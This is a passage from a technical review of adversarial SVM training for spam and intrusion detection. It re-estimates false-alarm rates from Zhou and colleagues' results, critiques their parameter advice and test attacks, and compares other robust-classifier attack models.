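Accuracy lumps missed attacks together with false alarms, and Zhou and colleagues do not report the two separately. The results at f_attack = 1 make it possible to estimate both. Let p be the share of test points that are malicious and F the share of benign points that a classifier flags. When every malicious point is a copy of a random benign one, the classifier flags about the same share F of both classes, so its accuracy is

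pF + (1 − p)(1 − F).

If a classifier flags malicious points at the same rate F as benign ones, and malicious points make up a share p of the data, its accuracy is (1 − p)(1 − F) + pF. With classes of equal size this is 0.5 for any F, which is why every classifier scored 0.500 on the simulated data. It is 0.606 − 0.212F on Spambase, where p = 0.394, and 0.394 + 0.212F on web spam, where p = 0.606. The ordinary SVM's accuracy of 0.586 on Spambase therefore implies that it flagged about 9% of legitimate messages. The attack doesn't change benign points, so F should be the same at every attack strength, and the share of malicious points caught can be calculated from the rest of the accuracy.

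| Classifier | False alarms | Caught, f_attack = 0 | Caught, 0.5 | Caught, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, SVM (free-range experiment) | 9% | 84% | 49% | 33% |
| Spambase, free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 7% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
| Spambase, SVM (restrained experiment) | 7% | 81% | 50% | 31% |
| Spambase, restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 9% | 83% | 76% | 65% |
| Web spam, SVM (free-range experiment) | 16% | 89% | 51% | 33% |
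| Web spam, free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 20% | 73% | 69% | 54% |
| Web spam, SVM (restrained experiment) | 16% | 89% | 54% | 30% |
| Web spam, restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 28% | 94% | 81% | 59% |

These estimates are rough. On Spambase, a 0.005 difference in accuracy changes F by more than two percentage points, so the 7% and 9% should count as equal.

Comparing false alarms helps show whether an AD-SVM catches more attacks because its weights are better or merely because it flags more of everything. On Spambase, the AD-SVMs caught about twice as much of the heavily altered spam as the ordinary SVM, with about as many false alarms. Lowering the ordinary SVM's threshold could not do that, so the AD-SVMs' weights were probably better. Free-range training tends to keep words such as "free" longest. Legitimate mail mostly lacks these words, so a filter that relies on them can detect the traces left in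 a diluted spam message.

The Spambase filters raised fewer false alarms when trained against a stronger assumed attack. The estimated false-alarm rate fell from about 13% at C_δ = 0.9 to 4% at C_δ = 0.1, but the filter at C_δ = 0.1 caught only 65% of unaltered spam. It was drifting towards the majority label, "legitimate", as happens before a collapse.

The restrained AD-SVM did less well on web spam. With C_ξ = 0.5, it flagged about 28% of benign pages, compared with 16% for the ordinary SVM. Without an attack, its accuracy stays close to the SVM's at the mildest settings, but its estimated false alarm rate rises with each increase in C_ξ, to about 40% at 0.9. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless write that the restrained model suffers no loss on web spam when there is no attack. An ordinary SVM with a threshold low enough to flag 28% of benign pages would also catch more spam, but nobody has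 published a comparison of the two models at that false alarm rate.

The web spam row for C_f = 0.5 does not fit this analysis. Its last column implies that the classifiers flagged 84% of benign pages, which would limit accuracy on unaltered pages to at most 0.67, but the reported accuracy is 0.684. The columns therefore can't all come from the same ten classifiers. Most likely, each attack strength had its own training samples, and at this setting some classifiers collapsed and others didn't. That would also explain why accuracy rises from 0.617 to 0.658 as the attack gets stronger.

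### Setting C_f, C_δ and C_ξ

Zhou and colleagues recommend a C_f of at most 0.3 for the free-range model, and either a C_δ of at most 0.5 or a C_ξ of at least 0.5 for the restrained model. To find an exact value, they suggest starting with one that performs well in cross-validation against the attacks domain experts expect, then strengthening the assumed attack until just before performance deteriorates.

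The validation data must include altered points for this to work. On unaltered web pages, accuracy falls with every increase in C_f up to the point of collapse and with every increase in C_ξ, so ordinary cross-validation would always choose the weakest attack available. The defender also has to decide how common attacks are. If a share a of the malicious points is altered, overall accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy with and without the attack. This average determines how large a must be for an AD-SVM to be more accurate than the ordinary SVM. The table gives these values for attacks at f_attack = 0.5, with changes in accuracy measured against the SVM in the same experiment.

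| Data | Setting | Change without attack | Change at f_attack = 0.5 | Share of attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping simulated | C_f = 0.1 | −0.004 | +0.056 | 7% |
| Overlapping simulated | C_f = 0.3 | −0.073 | +0.092 | 44% |
| Spambase | C_f = 0.5 | −0.011 | +0.094 | 10% |
| Spambase | C_δ = 0.5 | −0.010 | +0.088 | 10% |
| Web spam | C_f = 0.1 | −0.060 | +0.083 | 42% |
| Web spam | C_f = 0.3 | −0.114 | +0.088 | 56% |
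| Web spam | C_ξ = 0.5 | −0.016 | +0.113 | 12% |

By this measure, a C_f of 0.3 is too high for data with overlapping classes, but no single limit on C_f suits both collections. On web spam, 0.3 helps only if more than half of the spam pages are disguised. On Spambase, 0.3 is lower than necessary, since 0.5 loses one more point on unaltered mail but gains three at f_attack = 0.7.

The advice for the restrained model fits the results better, but it also needs a lower limit on C_δ. A C_δ of 0.1 follows the advice, yet with no attack it lost 12 points on the well-separated simulated data and nearly 5 on Spambase. Values from 0.3 to 0.5 did well on both. On web spam, C_ξ values of 0.5 and 0.7 are reasonable, while 0.9 scores lower than both at every attack strength except 0.7 and 1. The choice of C_ξ made no difference on the overlapping simulated data.

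Strengthening the attack until performance begins to deteriorate is also riskier for C_f than for the other two parameters. On the well-separated data, accuracy falls from 0.996 to 0.882 to 0.500 over two 0.2 steps in C_f, so a small error in the estimated ranges could lead a defender to choose a setting where accuracy collapses. Zhou and colleagues also based the recommended ranges on the test results, without checking them on fresh data.

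### Limits of the 2012 evaluation

The test attack ignores the classifier and moves every feature towards a random benign value, even where the move makes a message look more like spam. An attacker who knew the weights would change only the features that help spam evade detection. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) simulates such an attacker on e-mails from 2007. Its features record only whether a word is present, and the attacker adds or disguises the words with the largest weights. All its test spam got past linear SVMs and logistic regression after the attacker changed 30 to 50 words, depending on the classifier. A well-informed spammer might therefore push the ordinary SVM's detection on Spambase below the 31% to 33% measured at f_attack = 0.7, and might also push the AD-SVMs below their measured rates.

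Biggio and his co-authors also score the filters differently, counting only the part of the ROC curve with false-alarm rates up to 10%, because blocking a legitimate message does much more harm than letting spam through. According to UCI's description of Spambase, false positives are very undesirable, and a filter with none of them lets through 20–25% of the spam. The 2012 accuracy figures count both kinds of error equally, and a web-spam filter that flags 28% of benign pages would be unusable in most settings.

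Moving points in feature space can also produce data that no attacker could create. The web-spam vectors all have length one, but any point partway between two different vectors is shorter. Rescaling would return a real altered page's vector to length one, so the test used vectors that no real page could have.

The published averages have no error bars. The accuracy of the repeated SVM baseline differs by 0.019 on Spambase at f_attack = 0.5 and by 0.022 on web spam at f_attack = 0.7, which gives some idea of the noise. Gains of 10 points over the SVM are well outside that range, but many differences between neighbouring parameter settings fall within it. Zhou and colleagues also trained the AD-SVMs in CVX and the baselines in Weka, a machine-learning package, and do not report the value of C for either, so some of the gap between them could come from different settings.

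*Sparse Bayesian Adversarial Learning Using Relevance Vector Machine Ensembles*, by three of the same researchers (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham), shows how much such choices matter. They used the same two spam collections and nearly the same test attack, with a little random noise added, but trained on 5% of the Spambase training half instead of 10% and cut the web-spam features to 50. At f_attack = 0.3, the ordinary SVM's error on Spambase was 37.5%, about twice the 19% in the AD-SVM paper. The one-class SVM, which was the worst classifier on Spambase in the AD-SVM paper, had the lowest error up to f_attack = 0.5. The researchers cite the AD-SVM but leave it out of the comparison.

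### Later tests

No one appears to have published an independent repetition of the spam experiments. The closest work, *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, includes a free-range AD-SVM with C_f = 0.1 among its baselines but tests it on pairs of image classes, including automobiles and trucks from CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs) and handwritten zeros and fours from MNIST8m. The comparison classifier, trained without an attack model, is a kernel SVM, which can draw curved boundaries.

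Four standard attacks altered the test images. FGSM takes one step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, PGD takes several smaller steps within the same limit, C&W searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and ZOO uses only the classifier's outputs. The table gives average percentage accuracy over ten trials.

| Attack | Photographs, kernel SVM | Photographs, AD-SVM | Digits, kernel SVM | Digits, AD-SVM |
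|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.65 | 73.65 | 99.48 | 98.39 |
| FGSM | 65.10 | 70.00 | 98.82 | 97.61 |
| PGD | 63.32 | 60.39 | 97.82 | 98.81 |
| C&W | 47.30 | 48.82 | 89.42 | 87.26 |
| ZOO | 52.76 | 50.00 | 91.90 | 88.39 |

The AD-SVM does better than the kernel SVM in three of the eight attacked cases. This is weak evidence for or against free-range training, because the two models differ in the shape of their boundaries as well as in how they are trained. An ordinary linear SVM would have been the right comparison.

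The attack results are also odd for a linear classifier. Its score changes at the same rate everywhere, so the single full-size step in FGSM shifts the score as far as the limit allows, and PGD should not reduce accuracy more than FGSM does within the same limit. Yet PGD reduced the AD-SVM's accuracy on photographs by almost 10 points more than FGSM did, and on digits the AD-SVM was more accurate under PGD than on unaltered images. One possible explanation is that the altered images were designed to fool a different model.

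Training the AD-SVM on photographs took about 10 to 11 hours, compared with around 20 minutes for the kernel SVM. Training it on digits took more than 40 hours. The experiment used CVX. If it also used the published program, which has two auxiliary variables for every feature of every image, much of that time was avoidable.

More recent work with other classifiers supports the general warning about overestimating the attacker. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers against an adversary who had to keep each altered message similar to the original. They tested the classifiers on data from later years, which is more realistic than a simulated attack. They measured similarity by the angle between the two messages' numerical representations, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. They tried minimum similarities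 of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and the loosest limit, 0.9, consistently gave the lowest median performance. Compared with an adversary under no limit, a minimum of 0.999 improved performance only somewhat but made it far less dependent on the random starting point of the training.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses newer testing methods to compare kernel classifiers with neural networks. For each test input, it searches for a change within a set limit that makes the classifier wrong. It then repeats the search using only the classifier's outputs, in case the first search fails for technical reasons. For tabular data, it uses an attack that keeps the altered records valid. The comparison includes kernel SVMs but no AD-SVM.

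For an AD-SVM or any other linear classifier, such a test would not need a search, because the closed forms derived earlier give the worst-case score of every malicious test point under either attack model. One pass over the test data would therefore be enough to report exactly how many attacks the classifier catches at each C_f, C_δ or C_ξ, along with its false-alarm rate.

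## Applying the two attack models to network intrusion data

Zhou and colleagues mention intrusion detection in the first sentence of their 2012 paper, but the paper contains no experiment on it. Later that year, they tested their relevance vector machine on simulated data and the same two spam collections. Their 2019 survey describes both attack models again and mentions intrusion detection, also without a test. A search found no later tests of either AD-SVM, or a close variant, on any of four widely used sources of intrusion data (KDD Cup 99, NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and the CIC-IDS sets).

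Suitable data existed before the method did. KDD Cup 99 has about 4.9 million training records of network connections, each with 41 features and a label. NSL-KDD, a 2009 revision, removes the many redundant records and rebalances the classes, as *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) explains. *Intrusion Detection Systems Using Support Vector Machines* (2022) surveys the many studies that apply SVMs to these two datasets, but results for an SVM trained without an attack model are not evidence of how an AD-SVM would perform.

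Research on related classifiers doesn't settle the matter either. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (Farokhi, 2019) derives a linear SVM for normally distributed data and an adversary who avoids large changes. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) compares several robust SVMs on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files.

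The spam results are a poor guide to intrusion detection, where false alarms are a greater problem. Kantarcioglu and Xi's tutorial slides list high false-positive rates and the high cost of errors among the field's known difficulties. On a network with a million benign flows a day, a detector that flags 1% of them raises 10,000 false alarms. The AD-SVMs in the spam tests probably flagged far more than 1% of legitimate email.

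Attacks are also rare in most real traffic, which makes collapse more likely. Suppose the training data contain 50 malicious flows and 100,000 benign ones. By the rule for classes of unequal size, the AD-SVM collapses and labels all traffic benign once the attack model allows the mean of the malicious flows to reach the mean of any 50 benign flows, including the 50 that most resemble attacks. Training on equal numbers of each class would delay the collapse, but the defender would then have to adjust the threshold for real traffic.

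### A flow that cannot exist

Many intrusion detectors classify flows. A flow record summarises the packets that two machines exchange in one connection, using features such as the number of packets, their total size and the connection's duration. Some features are calculated from others, such as the byte rate, which is the number of bytes divided by the duration.

In Kantarcioglu and Xi's example, an intruder can slow a download of stolen data to avoid notice. Suppose the intruder downloads 50 megabytes in 100 seconds. A hypothetical linear detector gives positive weights to duration, bytes and byte rate, and negative weights to packets and the protocol code. The first three features have a minimum of zero, the packet count has a maximum of 100,000, and the protocol codes run from 1 to 17. The table shows the original flow, its worst-case positions under two free-range attacks, and a real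 flow that downloads the same data more slowly.

| Feature | Original flow | All features move, C_f = 0.2 | Only duration and rate move, C_f = 0.2 | Real flow, slowed to 500 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (s) | 100 | 80 | 80 | 500 |
| Bytes (millions) | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Packets | 40,000 | 52,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Protocol code | 6 | 8.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Byte rate in the record (kB/s) | 500 | 400 | 400 | 100 |
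| Bytes divided by duration (kB/s) | 500 | 500 | 625 | 100 |

When all features move, the resulting record is impossible in two ways. Its byte rate is 400 kB/s, but a flow of 40 megabytes in 80 seconds has a rate of 500 kB/s. Its protocol code is 8.2, but protocol codes are whole numbers, such as 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP.

*Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025) distinguishes syntactic constraints, which keep each value within reasonable limits, from semantic constraints, which keep related features consistent. The feature box enforces only the syntactic constraints. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that the protocol determines which flags and services are valid. UDP has no connection flags, for instance, so an adversary who changes the protocol code from TCP to UDP but leaves the flag counts unchanged produces another impossible record.

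The idea of a small change can be meaningless for a discrete feature. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program's call to write a file. It is unclear whether replacing it with a call to read a file or with a call to write to the system registry would be the smaller change.

The restrained model's target has the same problem. If 70% of benign flows use TCP and 30% use UDP, the centroid has a protocol code of 9.3. A defender can replace the code with two yes-or-no features, one for each protocol, but the centroid then has values of 0.7 and 0.3. With C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.5, an adversary who benefits from both changes can move a TCP flow's values from 1 and 0 to about 0.73 and 0.15, which describe neither protocol.

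Even the centroid's numerical features can be inconsistent with one another. Take two benign flows of one megabyte each, one lasting 10 seconds and the other 100. Their rates are 100 and 10 kB/s, so the centroid has a duration of 55 seconds and a rate of 55 kB/s. But one megabyte in 55 seconds is about 18 kB/s. Using a single observed flow as the target avoids this problem, but moving a record part of the way to it can still produce an impossible record.

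### The cost of slowing the theft

The slowed theft shows that the free-range model can also leave out attacks that are possible. Suppose the invented detector adds 0.001 to the score for each second of duration and 0.005 for each kB/s. These two features contribute 0.1 + 2.5 = 2.6 to the score of the original flow. If the intruder still takes all 50 megabytes, but over T seconds, the contribution is

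0.001T + 250/T.

The total is lowest, at 1, when T = 500 and both terms are 0.5. Slowing the download further makes the flow more suspicious, because the longer duration adds more to the total than the lower rate removes. At 1,000 seconds the total is 1.25.

A free-range adversary can lower duration and rate at the same time. Both features have a minimum of zero, so the lowest possible contribution is (1 − C_f) × 2.6. At C_f = 0.2 this is 2.08, so the defender prepares for a much weaker attack than the real one. At C_f = 0.8 it is 0.52, which no real flow carrying all 50 megabytes can reach.

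A C_f of about 0.62 would give the right worst case for this flow. For a theft of 5 megabytes in 10 seconds, the two features contribute 2.51 at first and about 0.32 at the speed that is best for the intruder, so the right C_f would be about 0.87. The right value also depends on the weights, which the defender doesn't know before training.

The models also don't penalize the adversary for changes within the limits, whereas an actual thief who slows a download has to wait longer for the data and might get caught in the meantime. In the example, extending the download from 400 to 500 seconds lowers the score by only 0.025. The modelled adversary would always make this change, even though a thief in a hurry probably wouldn't bother.

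When C_δ is high, the restrained model lets a thief slow a download only slightly if its original rate is far above the benign average. If that average is 20 kB/s, r for an original rate of 500 kB/s is 480/520, or about 0.92. With C_ξ = C_δ = 1, the thief can slow to only 463 kB/s, which adds about 8 seconds to the download. Lowering C_δ to 0.5 lets the thief slow to about 242 kB/s, roughly half the original speed. Network rates and durations often differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, so a high C_δ can rule out slowdowns that an attacker could easily accept.

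Taking logarithms would make these differences smaller, but then the choice of units would matter. Changing the units adds a constant to every value of a logarithmic feature, and the restrained model's limits depend on where zero lies. With C_ξ = C_δ = 1, the logarithm of the thief's rate can move about 86% of the way to the target if the defender measures rates in bytes per second, but only 30% if the defender uses megabytes per second.

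### A separate parameter for each feature

Zhou and colleagues propose a parameter vector that lets the defender set C_f to zero for each feature the attacker cannot change. In the example, this keeps the bytes, packets and protocol code fixed while duration and rate change.

In the restrained model, the defender has to set C_ξ to zero to keep a feature fixed. Setting C_δ to zero instead allows more movement, and when C_ξ = 1, the feature can move all the way to its target. A defender who follows the general advice to tune C_δ and leave C_ξ at 1 therefore cannot reliably keep a feature fixed.

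Deciding which features an attacker controls is harder than it looks. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) sorts them into three groups:

- directly controllable features, such as the number of packets the attacker sends
- indirectly controllable features, such as statistics over many flows, which the attacker can influence by repeating an action
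- uncontrollable features, which depend on the remote machine or the network.

Researchers don't all agree on which features an attacker can change. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) lets the attacker change the number of packets in the backward direction, which the other machine normally sends. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) lets the attacker change packet-length statistics and the byte rate, although both depend partly on the victim's responses. The paper justifies this choice as cautious because removing some of the attacker's options could only make detectors look more robust. That reasoning suits its tests of trained detectors, but in AD-SVM training, overestimating the attacker's control can remove useful features from the classifier.

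Fixing a feature also helps prevent collapse. When the classes are equal in size, a free-range AD-SVM keeps working if the class means differ on even one fixed feature. This protection is weaker when malicious flows are rare, because some group of benign flows may have the same average on that feature as the malicious ones.

A defender choosing features should consider more than how hard they are to change. Kantarcioglu and Xi compare three features in a game where the attacker earns a profit of at most 1 from an undetected item and loses part of it for each unit of change. Benign values average 1 on every feature, the standard deviation is 1 in both classes, and the classes are equally common. They report the equilibrium errors, and the errors without an attack can be calculated from the distributions.

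| Malicious mean | Profit lost per unit of change | Error without attack | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The middle feature is the best under attack, although it is neither the most informative beforehand nor the hardest to change. A free-range AD-SVM with a separate C_f for each feature similarly compares the distance between the classes with how much the attacker can reduce it.

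Separate parameters still cannot represent the link between duration and byte rate. To include the slowed theft, the box must contain both the original flow (100 seconds at 500 kB/s) and the slow one (500 seconds at 100 kB/s), so it also contains a flow of 100 seconds at 100 kB/s. Such a flow would carry only 10 megabytes, but its record can still show 50. Duration and byte rate would together contribute 0.6 to its score, less than the minimum of 1 for a real theft of 50 megabytes.

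Some dependencies are easy to remove before training. If total packets are the sum of forward and backward packets, the defender can drop the total, because a linear classifier can put the same weight on both parts. Ratios require a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of the byte rate is the logarithm of bytes minus the logarithm of duration, so a linear classifier that uses those two doesn't need the rate. This works for the free-range model, in which units do not matter. However, sums are no longer linear on a logarithmic scale, so no single scale removes both kinds of dependency.

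Another option is to change only the features that the attacker controls directly and then recalculate the rest, as *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* does for packet and byte rates. A defender could list several valid versions of each malicious flow and add one linear constraint per version to the quadratic program. Training would remain convex, but the closed form for the box would no longer apply, and the classifier would be robust only to the listed versions.

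### Altered features and real traffic

Researchers distinguish feature-space attacks, which change the numbers in a record, from problem-space attacks, which change the traffic itself. AD-SVMs are trained against feature-space attacks. Recent work on other classifiers suggests that tests in feature space can understate or exaggerate the threat from real traffic.

*Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues that such tests cover real attacks because every change to the traffic becomes a change in the features. This is true only if the test includes all the feature values that altered traffic can produce. The box at C_f = 0.2 did not include the slowed theft. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) found a similar gap in an experiment. A defence's guarantee in feature space did not cover changes to the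 traffic itself, because small changes in traffic can cause large changes in features. The paper suggests defining guarantees by limits on traffic changes instead, such as the number of added packets.

Feature-space tests can also exaggerate the threat by including flows that no attacker could produce. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an earlier theory of side-effect features, which change as an unintended result of a real modification. An intruder who slows a download to reduce its byte rate also makes it last longer. A test that changes only the rate omits the longer duration, so it may count an attack as successful when a detector would catch the real flow.

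Recalculating the derived features solves only part of this problem. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, which tests detectors on a corrected version of the CIC-IDS2017 collection, enforces eight rules for derived features in its altered flows. This removes the most obvious inconsistencies but doesn't guarantee that any sequence of packets matches the altered record. The experiments also did not include adversarial training. In an AD-SVM, impossible flows can affect the weights, and correcting the test data afterwards would not undo that effect.

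An assumed change can also look small on scaled data but be large in the original units. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, fell from 99.98% to about 27% under an FGSM attack of strength 0.01. If a defender scales durations from 0 to 1 and the longest flow lasts 1,000 seconds, a change of 0.01 is 10 seconds, which may be many times the length of an ordinary request. A small C_f can likewise allow a large change when a feature has a few extreme values.

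Both attack models also assume that future attacks will be altered versions of those in the training data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cybersecurity and Computer Vision* (2021), Xi, a co-author of the 2012 paper, questions how often this is true. She observes that attackers update their tools often and that the signatures of malicious traffic can change suddenly. Altered images, she writes, differ only slightly from the originals, while new attacks in cybersecurity often have very different properties from the training data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* likewise concludes that a model robust to altered versions of known attacks can't necessarily detect new types. A larger C_f might catch some new attacks by chance, but it would also raise the risk of collapse.

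Data for a more realistic test of the AD-SVM already exist. In *ASNM Datasets*, Homoliak and Hanacek describe two collections from 2015 and 2018 in which they disguised traffic while the TCP connections were running, so every altered record comes from a real flow. They also disguised some legitimate traffic, which the AD-SVM assumes never happens, so a test should report results for those flows separately. A researcher could train both AD-SVMs and an ordinary SVM on the unaltered flows, set each threshold to give 1% false alarms on legitimate traffic, and compare how many disguised attacks each one detects.

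## Other ways to limit the attacker in a robust classifier

The free-range and restrained models both limit how far an attacker can move each feature of a malicious point. Other robust classifiers limit how many features the attacker can change or the total distance the point can move, or they penalize the attacker for each change. The choice affects which weights the classifier learns and how much accuracy it loses on unaltered data.

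### Intervals around every point

In 2003, El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis derived a minimax classifier for training data whose exact values are uncertain. According to Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, it minimises the worst-case loss when each training point can lie anywhere in a box around its recorded position. If feature j of point i can vary by up to s_ij in either direction, the worst-case hinge loss of that point is

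max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b) + Σ_j s_ij |w_j|).

The sum is an L1 penalty like the one in the free-range model, but it applies to benign points as well as malicious ones. In the earlier two-point example, with a benign point at −1 and a malicious one at +1, equal intervals leave the boundary at 0, so the defender gets no extra protection against disguised attacks and no extra false alarms.

This is a sensible model of measurement error, which affects both classes. Against spammers it is more cautious than necessary, since nobody disguises legitimate mail as spam. With classes of equal size and the same intervals for every point, the classifier stops working once the intervals extend half the distance between the class means on every feature. If only malicious points could move, it would keep working until the intervals extended the full distance.

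Both AD-SVMs are special cases of interval training in which benign points have intervals of zero width. In 2012, Zhou and her co-authors added a way to choose the intervals.

Boxes ignore correlations between features, such as that between a download's duration and its byte rate. Brückner and Scheffer also describe the minimax probability machine of Lanckriet and colleagues, which in effect replaces the boxes with ellipsoids. It minimises the worst-case probability of misclassification given each class's mean and covariance, so it can account for such correlations.

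*Interval data classification under partial information* relaxes the worst-case requirement by requiring only that the classifier label each uncertain example correctly with high probability. It describes the resulting classifiers as less conservative than existing ones, with wider margins. This requirement can be much weaker than handling the worst case. If 57 equally weighted features vary independently and uniformly within intervals of the same width, the worst-case score is about 13 standard deviations from the average. Random errors would almost never move the score that far, but a spammer can choose changes that all push it in the same direction.

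### Deleting a limited number of features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, started from the idea that a classifier shouldn't put too much weight on any single feature. Their adversary can delete up to K features from an example by setting them to zero, so the limit is on the number of changes rather than their size.

Feature j contributes w_j x_ij to a malicious point's score, so the worst deletion removes the K largest positive contributions. In the invented spam filter, the message (2, 1, 0) gets 2 from "free", 1.5 from "money" and nothing from "george", and its score is 2.5. With K = 1, the spammer deletes "free" and the score falls to 0.5. With K = 2, the spammer also deletes "money", the score falls to −1 and the message gets through.

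Duality again turns the adversary's maximum into a minimum that fits inside the SVM's quadratic program. The sum of the K largest positive contributions equals the smallest value of

K z_i + Σ_j v_ij, subject to z_i + v_ij ≥ w_j x_ij, z_i ≥ 0 and v_ij ≥ 0.

In the example with K = 1, the best choice is z = 1.5 and v = 0.5 for "free". This gives a total of 2, which equals the contribution of "free".

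Deletion is a good model of a spammer who replaces "free" with "fr3e" throughout a message, which the restrained model often rules out. But it doesn't cover the good-word attack, because setting a feature to zero can't add a word to the message. It also makes little sense for features where zero doesn't mean absence. For example, deleting the duration of a network flow would imply that a download took no time.

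### Ordinary regularisation as a defence

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that an ordinary SVM already guards against a certain kind of disturbance. Suppose an adversary can move points of either class in any direction, but the distances must add up to no more than c over the whole training set. If no hyperplane separates the two classes, minimising the worst-case hinge loss is the same as minimising

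c||w|| + Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)).

Moving a point by a distance r changes its score by at most r||w||, so an adversary with a total budget of c can add at most c||w|| to the total loss. When the classes overlap, any boundary leaves at least one point on the wrong side. That point already has a positive loss, so the adversary can use the entire budget on it and add the full c||w||. If the classes are separable, c||w|| is only an upper limit on the added loss.

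An SVM penalises ½||w||² instead of ||w||, but the two forms give the same classifier when the budget c equals ||w||/C, where C is the SVM's training constant and ||w|| is the length of its final weight vector. The invented filter's weight vector has a length of about 2.69. If the filter had been trained on 230 overlapping messages with C = 1, the budget would be about 2.69 percentage points for the whole set, or 0.012 per message, which is far less than a spammer changes by adding a single word.

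A smaller C means a larger budget, so a defender can make an ordinary SVM more robust by regularising it more strongly. A fair comparison with an AD-SVM should therefore involve tuning C for both. An AD-SVM also keeps the ½||w||² term, so it protects against small disturbances to any point as well as the larger changes that its attack model allows for malicious points.

Xu and colleagues criticise models that give every point its own limit. If each of m points can move by c, the total movement can reach mc and the penalty can be m times as large as under a shared limit of c, which they consider overly conservative. They note that ordinary regularised classifiers often outperform classifiers trained with separate limits under neutral noise. For evasion, however, separate limits are more realistic because altering one message doesn't reduce a spammer's ability to alter the next, although they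 lower accuracy on clean data more.

### How the limit shapes the weights

Xu and colleagues' result also holds for other measures of distance, each with its own penalty. To see how much the measure matters, suppose a benign point is at (0, 0), a malicious point is at (2, 1), only the malicious point can move, and C is large. An ordinary SVM weights the two features in the ratio 2:1. The table shows the weights after training against four attackers.

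| Limit on the malicious point | Largest fall in score (positive weights) | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature changes by at most 1 | w₁ + w₂ | 1:0 |
| Straight-line distance of at most 1 | √(w₁² + w₂²) | 2:1 |
| Changes add up to at most 1 | the larger of w₁ and w₂ | 1:1 |
| One feature deleted | the larger of 2w₁ and w₂ | 1:2 |

A separate limit for each feature, as in the free-range model, lets the attacker close the gap on the second feature completely, so the classifier ignores that feature. If one limit applies to the total change across all features, the attacker puts the whole change into the feature with the largest weight, and the best defence is to make the weights equal. If the attacker deletes features instead, the best defence is to make each feature contribute equally to the malicious point's score. Weights of 1 and 2 achieve this, with each feature contributing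 2.

Free-range training and deletion training can therefore push the weights in opposite directions. The 1:0 classifier fails if an attacker deletes the first feature, because the malicious point then scores the same as the benign one. Spammers who misspell or add whole words are closer to the attackers in the last two rows. The 2012 tests couldn't reveal this weakness, because the simulated attack moved every feature by the same fraction.

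Spreading the weight across more words forces an attacker to make more changes. Suppose a spam message contains ten suspicious words that together add 5 to its score, and b = −2.5. If each word has a weight of 0.5, the spammer must disguise six of them. If one word has a weight of 3 and the others share the remaining 2, disguising that one word is enough. However, equal weights make a reliable word count no more than an unreliable one, which can reduce accuracy on unaltered mail.

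### Attackers with their own goals

All these models assume that the attacker wants to do the defender as much harm as possible. In their 2019 survey, Zhou and colleagues say that free-range training is often too pessimistic and that restrained training performs very well however severe the real attacks are. Their 2012 results don't fully support the second claim, since restrained training gained almost nothing on the overlapping simulated data.

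Brückner and Scheffer reject the zero-sum assumption, as Dalvi and colleagues had done. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, add that zero-sum models are especially conservative with hinge loss. In the invented filter, a free-range attack at C_f = 1 moves the spam to a score of −7, for a hinge loss of 8. A spammer who stops just past the boundary also gets the message through, but causes a loss of only about 1.

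Brückner and Scheffer instead give the sender separate costs. The defender still moves first, by choosing w, which makes this a Stackelberg game. The sender of a message x then replaces it with the z that minimises

ℓ(w·z) + (ρ/2) ||z − x||²,

where ℓ is the sender's loss from a high spam score and ρ is the price of changing the message. The solution is

z = x − (ℓ′(w·z)/ρ) w,

where ℓ′ is the slope of ℓ. Every change is therefore directly opposite to the weight vector, and a higher price makes it smaller.

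If ℓ is the score, its slope is 1 and every message moves by w/ρ, including legitimate ones, whose senders also want them delivered. All scores fall by ||w||²/ρ. In an SVM with a free constant b, the defender could cancel this by raising b by the same amount, without changing the weights. In the two-point example with ρ = 2, the boundary moves from 0 to −0.5, as if the defender had lowered the threshold of an ordinary SVM. Brückner and Scheffer's formula has no separate constant, so the weights can change too.

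They also tried a logistic loss, log(1 + e^s) for a score s, which gives senders less and less to gain as the score falls. For the two-point example with w = 1, b = 0 and ρ = 1, the malicious point moves by about 0.60 and the benign one by about 0.23. This is closer to how real senders behave, since most people who write legitimate mail don't edit it to get past a filter. In an experiment with ρ = 4, the modelled senders added or deleted about 32 words per spam message and 3 per legitimate one.

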